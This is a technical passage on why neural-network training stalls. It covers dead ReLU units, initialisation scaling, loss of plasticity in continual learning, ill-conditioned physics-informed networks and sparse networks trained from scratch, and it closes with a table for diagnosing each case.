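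Large models also stop training long before they reach a critical point. The loss of the 375-billion-weight model was 1.01 after 50,000 steps of its second phase and 0.98 at the end, after 240,000. When the loss falls this slowly, the model could be near its best, crossing a gently sloping plateau or moving along a narrow valley. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need the gradient and the Hessian on the training data at several points in the run, but developers rarely publish them.

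Published runs are a biased sample. In the first phase of training the largest K2 model, 69% of the spikes happened in stretches that the team later discarded, so a plot of the final run would leave them out. The team published its logs, which is unusual. Researchers also typically try several step sizes and report the best one, which leaves out runs that failed because of a poor step size.

Repeated training runs are scarce for the largest networks. Van der Wal and colleagues repeated runs only for models of up to 410 million weights because of the cost. That is about a thousandth the size of the largest K2 model. Two of their ten runs at 410 million weights had loss spikes and ended as outliers, but ten runs are too few to establish whether such failures become more common as models grow.

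## Settings where training does stall

In several settings, training reliably fails to reach a much lower loss that researchers know the network can achieve. A critical point is one possible cause. The loss can also be so much steeper in some directions than in others that any step small enough to be stable makes too little progress in the flatter ones, or some weights can stop receiving any gradient.

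### Dead units and fading signals

A ReLU unit is *dead* if the sum it receives is negative on every training example. Its incoming weights then get no gradient because its slope is zero, and its outgoing weights get none because its output is zero.

One oversized gradient step can make a unit output 0 for every input, and its weights then get no gradient. Suppose a unit computes max(0, ax + b) for inputs x between 0 and 1, with a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 2. The network's output is too high by 1 on an example with x = 1. With the loss ½(output − target)², the gradient is 2 for both a and b. A step size of 0.5 changes them to −0.5 and −0.9, so ax + b is negative for every input. A step size of 0.05 changes them to 0.4 and 0, and the unit stays active for every x above 0.

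When a single unit dies, the other weights still receive gradients, so the network is not at a critical point. It trains as a network with one unit fewer. But if a whole layer dies in a network without skip connections, the output no longer depends on the input, and training can only find the best constant output.

Deep networks can also lose their gradient without any dead units if the starting weights are the wrong size. Suppose each unit has n inputs and random weights with mean zero and variance g²/n, where g is the *gain*. The mean square of a layer's weighted sums is then g² times the mean square of the previous layer's outputs. A ReLU sets about half of these sums to zero, which halves the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal's mean square by g²/2, so the signal keeps its size only if g = √2.

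With a gain of 1, the signal shrinks to 71% of its size in every layer. Here is the effect of several gains on the typical size of the output, relative to a gain of √2:

| Weights relative to the balanced size | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (gain 1) | 0.03 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1 (gain √2) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |
| 1.41 (gain 2) | 32 | 34 million |

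The gradient shrinks almost as much. In a ReLU network without biases, the derivative of the output with respect to any weight contains a factor from the weights of every other layer. With a gain of 1 and 50 layers, the derivative in every layer is therefore 0.71⁴⁹, or about 0.00000004, times its balanced size.

This scaling error puts the network in the same position as starting near the degenerate saddle at the origin. In the chain model from the section on flat saddles, 50 weights that all start at 0.71 take about 350,000 time units to escape, compared with about three if they start at 0.9. Rawal and DeWeese point out that training stops when its computing budget runs out, so the final model lacks whatever the network had not begun to learn by then. Weights that are too large instead produce huge gradients and steps that overshoot and can kill units.

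Three changes removed most of these failures:

- *Initialisation.* Kaiming initialisation, named after Kaiming He, uses the gain √2 for ReLUs, and other units have their own gains.
- *Normalisation.* Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside the network to a standard mean and variance, so an error in one layer's scale does not multiply through the layers after it.
- *Skip connections.* Each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. With one weight per layer, the output is (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)⋯(1 + w_L)x instead of w₁w₂⋯w_L x. If all the weights are zero, the output is x, and with target y every weight has the gradient (x − y)x. The origin is then no longer a critical point unless x already equals y or is zero.

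Networks with normalisation and skip connections can still stall from some initialisations. Goldblum and colleagues initialised a ResNet-18, which has both, with unusual biases, and it learned nothing.

### Learning one task after another

Well-scaled starting weights also help only at the start. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained one small convolutional network on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as cats and houses, which gives about half a million possible tasks. For each one, the network trained for 250 passes over 1,200 images, using SGD with momentum, and was then tested on 200 new images. It kept its weights from task to task, except those of the output layer, which were reset to zero.

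The tasks do not get harder, so falling accuracy means the network has become worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues call this *loss of plasticity*, which differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they were close to or below the level of a linear classifier at every step size. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

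They found the same decline in other settings:

- *More and more classes.* A ResNet-18 with normalisation, skip connections and weight decay learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time. It did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes at first, but worse after 40 classes. With all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.
- *Shuffled pixels.* Each of 800 tasks rearranged the pixels of all 60,000 MNIST images in a new way. Accuracy first rose from task to task and then fell steadily. The fall was smaller in networks with 10,000 units per layer than in narrower ones, but it did not disappear.
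- *A walking robot.* A simulated ant learned to walk by trial and error. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Its task stayed the same, but the data changed with its behaviour.

During the decline, some of the networks' units died, the weights grew, and the *effective rank* of the hidden layers fell. Up to 25% of units died in the shuffled-pixel tasks at a step size of 0.01. Pixel values in those tasks are never negative, so a dead unit in the first layer never recovered. Effective rank measures how many different signals a layer carries. It is 4 for four independent signals of equal strength, and about 1.2 if one of them has 97% of the total strength and the others 1% each.

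None of the three measures (weight size, dead units and effective rank) fully explains the loss of plasticity. Weight decay stopped the weights from growing and reduced the loss of plasticity, although units kept dying and the effective rank kept falling. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without changing the three measures much. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) reports that several candidate causes, including dead units and weight size, are each associated with better learning on some problems and worse learning on others.

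The usual noise and momentum did not prevent the decline. In the shuffled-pixel tasks, SGD used one example at a time, which maximizes minibatch noise. Adam, which includes momentum, did much worse, and about 60% of the units were dead.

Random changes to the weights themselves did help. Dohare and colleagues' *continual backpropagation* periodically replaces the least-used unit with a new one, about once every 200 steps in a layer of 512 units. The new unit gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so adding it doesn't change the network's output. Because the unit's output is not zero, its outgoing weights receive a gradient immediately. With this method, networks kept learning for thousands of tasks.

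### Traps for later learning

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, attribute the loss of plasticity to two kinds of region in weight space that gradient descent cannot leave. One contains networks with *frozen* units, whose slope is zero on all the data. The other contains networks with *cloned* units, which always produce the same output as each other. Both belong to the invariant sets towards which SGD can drift.

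The units' weights don't have to be identical for this. Suppose two units both output h. One unit in the next layer receives their outputs with weights 1 and 3, and another with weights 3 and 1, so each receives 4h. If the rest of the network is balanced in the same way, all four weights get the same gradient and change by the same amount, so the two sums of weights stay equal. This holds for any data, so the units remain clones even when the task changes. They also remain clones under momentum or Adam, provided the optimizer's running averages start out equal for both.

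Joudaki and colleagues trained a network, then built a wider copy in which every unit had exact clones. With SGD, the wider network followed the same path as the narrow one. In fully connected networks, a single step with random noise 1% the size of the gradient was enough to start an escape, so the region behaved like a saddle. Vision transformers left the region after a small disturbance but stayed close to it.

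In a separate test, fully connected, convolutional, residual and transformer networks trained on 40 five-class image tasks in turn. Dead or duplicate units became more common as training accuracy fell. Training accuracy is better evidence of stalling than the test accuracy Dohare and colleagues measured on ImageNet, because test accuracy can also fall when training goes well. However, the result is a correlation, and the theorem covers only exact clones, which ordinary training does not produce.

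Nearly identical units can separate, but perhaps not before training on a task ends. Suppose two units differ by one part in a million near a strict saddle, and the curvature times the step size is 0.0001. With momentum of 0.9, the difference grows by about 0.1% per step. Each ImageNet task in Dohare and colleagues' experiments lasted 3,000 steps, so the difference would grow only about twentyfold, to about 20 parts in a million. Joudaki and colleagues did not measure the curvature, so we don't know whether it is this small.

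The two groups disagree about normalisation. Joudaki and colleagues found that it generally kept units alive and the effective rank high. Dohare and colleagues found that it did so at first, but that the normalised network later had more dead units than one without normalisation. Their experiment had 800 tasks, while Joudaki and colleagues' had 40, so normalisation may delay the damage rather than prevent it.

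Prakash, He and colleagues found, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, that before a network fails to learn a new task, the Hessian at the start of that task has lost most of its meaningful curvature. Gradient descent then has few directions in which it can change the loss effectively. Together with the frozen and cloned units, this suggests that training stalls because the gradient signal is lost, not because the network is in a minimum surrounded by higher loss. Replacing units can also reverse the decline. When Joudaki and colleagues switched from SGD to continual backpropagation, which replaces units, halfway through 5 million examples, the rising loss began to fall again.

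### Networks that solve equations

A *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) learns the solution of a physical equation. It takes a position x and a time t and outputs a quantity u(x, t), such as temperature. The loss measures how badly u violates the equation at a set of points, plus its mismatch with known starting and boundary values. A perfect solution has a loss of zero, so failures are easy to recognise.

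Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed that PINNs fail on simple problems. One was the convection equation,

∂u/∂t + β·∂u/∂x = 0,

whose solution here is a sine wave moving at speed β, u = sin(x − βt). A network with four layers of 50 tanh units had an error of nearly 100% when β was above 10. The same network did far better when it first learned the equation for a small β, which they then raised in steps:

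| β | Error with ordinary training | Error when β rises gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

The network can represent the solution, but ordinary training fails to find it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues plotted the loss along two Hessian eigenvectors and concluded that training was stuck in a local minimum with a high loss. A plot of two directions cannot establish this, because the loss may fall in another direction.

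The equation itself suggests a different cause. If the network's output is wrong by e·sin x at all times, the left side of the equation is βe·cos x instead of zero, and for β = 50 its mean square is 1,250e². If the error instead moves with the wave, as e·sin(x − βt), it satisfies the equation exactly and adds to the loss only through the starting values, where its mean square is ½e². The loss therefore curves about 2,500 times more strongly for the stationary error than for the moving one.

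Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Training PINNs*, measured the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian in trained physics-informed neural networks. The largest were above 10,000 for a convection equation and above 100,000 for a wave equation, while many others were close to zero. Most of this disparity came from the part of the loss that contains the differential equation.

A loss whose curvature differs greatly between directions is slow to minimise even without any bad critical point. The largest curvature, L, limits the step size. With a step size of 1/L, gradient descent needs about 460,000 steps to shrink the error a hundredfold in a direction whose curvature is 100,000 times smaller than L. Momentum of 0.9 at the same step size reduces this to about 46,000.

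Rathore and colleagues then examined where training stopped. They ran Adam followed by L-BFGS, a *quasi-Newton* method, which estimates the curvature from recent changes in the gradient and rescales its steps accordingly. L-BFGS stopped making progress because it found no acceptable step size, but the gradient still had a length of about 0.001 to 0.01, so the network was not at a critical point. Continuing with gradient descent did not change the loss. Continuing with a Newton-type method that uses the Hessian cut it more than tenfold:

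| Equation | Loss after Adam and L-BFGS | Loss after the Newton-type method | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 0.0000060 | 0.00000036 | 0.42% | 0.19% |
| Wave | 0.0011 | 0.000061 | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Rounding can also stop L-BFGS early. *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a common implementation stops when the weights change by less than 10⁻⁷. Adjacent 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so rounding can trigger this test while the network is still far from a solution. In 32-bit arithmetic, all 2,000 random starts failed on the convection equation. When Xu and colleagues continued a failed run in 64-bit arithmetic, the loss fell slightly further without first rising, and the error dropped steeply. Training entirely in 64-bit arithmetic cut the average error for β = 50 from 69% to 0.6%.

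The continued run is good evidence against a minimum surrounded by higher loss, at least for that failure. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) rejects both the local-minimum and rounding explanations. It reports that failed networks reach a low loss but satisfy the equation only at the training points, and that 64-bit arithmetic does not help. On convection, Xu and colleagues' failed 32-bit runs had a loss of 0.013, compared with 0.000005 in 64 bits, so those runs had not fitted even the training points well. The two papers may describe different failures, which could be distinguished by checking the equation at points not used in training.

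Recent work mostly attributes the problem to curvature. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) still calls curvature the major hurdle, and describes Adam followed by a quasi-Newton method as reliable on a broad range of problems. *Towards solving General Relativity with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) also found quasi-Newton methods considerably faster than Adam. In *PINNeval* (2026), adding a quasi-Newton stage to SOAP, an optimiser that rescales gradients, reduced errors by up to four orders of magnitude. The quasi-Newton stage needed 64-bit numbers to work, but 64-bit numbers alone brought no gain. The quasi-Newton stage also stores a matrix as large as the Hessian, so it suits only small networks.

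### Sparse networks trained from scratch

In a *sparse* network, most weights are fixed at zero, which saves memory and computation. The usual way to make one is *pruning*, which means training the full network and removing the smallest weights along the way. Training the sparse network from the start takes less computation but gives worse results.

In *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2019), Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues studied sparse versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Pruning 80% of the weights barely reduced accuracy, and pruning 98% left it at 69%. They then trained networks with the same connections as the pruned ones from random weights. These ended with lower accuracy and higher training loss than the pruned networks, even when they started from the same random weights as the full network.

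The pruned network proves that a better solution exists with exactly these connections. Evci and colleagues looked for routes to it by measuring the training loss along several paths:

- From the starting weights, the loss fell all the way along a straight line to the pruned solution. It stayed almost level for a long time and then dropped sharply.
- From the weights that training reached, the straight line to the pruned solution crossed a barrier as high as the loss of a random network.
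- Curved paths between the two solutions had a much lower barrier, but none avoided it as long as the missing weights stayed at zero.
- When the path could use the missing weights too, the search consistently found curves with almost no barrier.

A function of two variables shows how this can happen:

(x² + y² − 1)² − 0.1x.

With y fixed at zero, the loss has a spurious minimum near x = −1, separated by a barrier from the better minimum near x = 1. The point near x = −1 becomes a strict saddle if y can also change, because a path around the circle x² + y² = 1 then leads down to the better minimum. Fixing weights at zero can therefore turn a saddle into a minimum.

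This makes sparse networks the best candidates among these cases for actual bad minima, but the evidence is incomplete. Evci and colleagues did not compute the Hessian, so they could not tell whether training had stopped at a minimum, at a saddle or in a narrow valley. Failing to find a path also does not prove that none exists. They cite a later result that the gap closes when the sparse network starts from weights the full network had reached after five passes through the data, so the starting point matters as well as the connections.

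### Telling the cases apart

Researchers recognised all these failures by comparing them with something better: a network trained from scratch on the same task, the known solution of an equation, or a pruned network. A high loss alone does not reveal the cause, but further checks help to narrow it down:

| Setting | Likely cause | Check | Do noise or momentum help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly scaled starting weights | Gradient fades or grows with depth | Size of signals and gradients in each layer before training | Momentum shortens the wait, but correct scaling removes it |
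| Dead units | No gradient for those units | Count the units that output zero on a large sample of the data | Minibatch noise does not, but resetting units does |
| Changing tasks | Dead or duplicate units, vanishing curvature | Dead units and effective rank at the start of each task | Random changes to the weights do, but ordinary minibatch noise and momentum do not prevent it |
| PINNs | Extreme differences in curvature, sometimes rounding | Gradient where training stops, a rerun in 64 bits, the equation at new points | Momentum helps somewhat, quasi-Newton methods much more |
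| Sparse networks | Unknown, possibly minima created by the missing weights | Loss of the pruned network, Hessian where training stops | Not tested separately, but extra weights open a way out |

Minibatch noise cannot free dead or cloned units, just as it cannot escape the invariant sets described earlier, but noise applied separately to each weight can break the symmetry between clones. A dead ReLU unit is harder to revive this way, because gradient descent does not amplify a small change until the unit becomes active on at least one example. Replacing the whole unit avoids waiting for noise to activate it.
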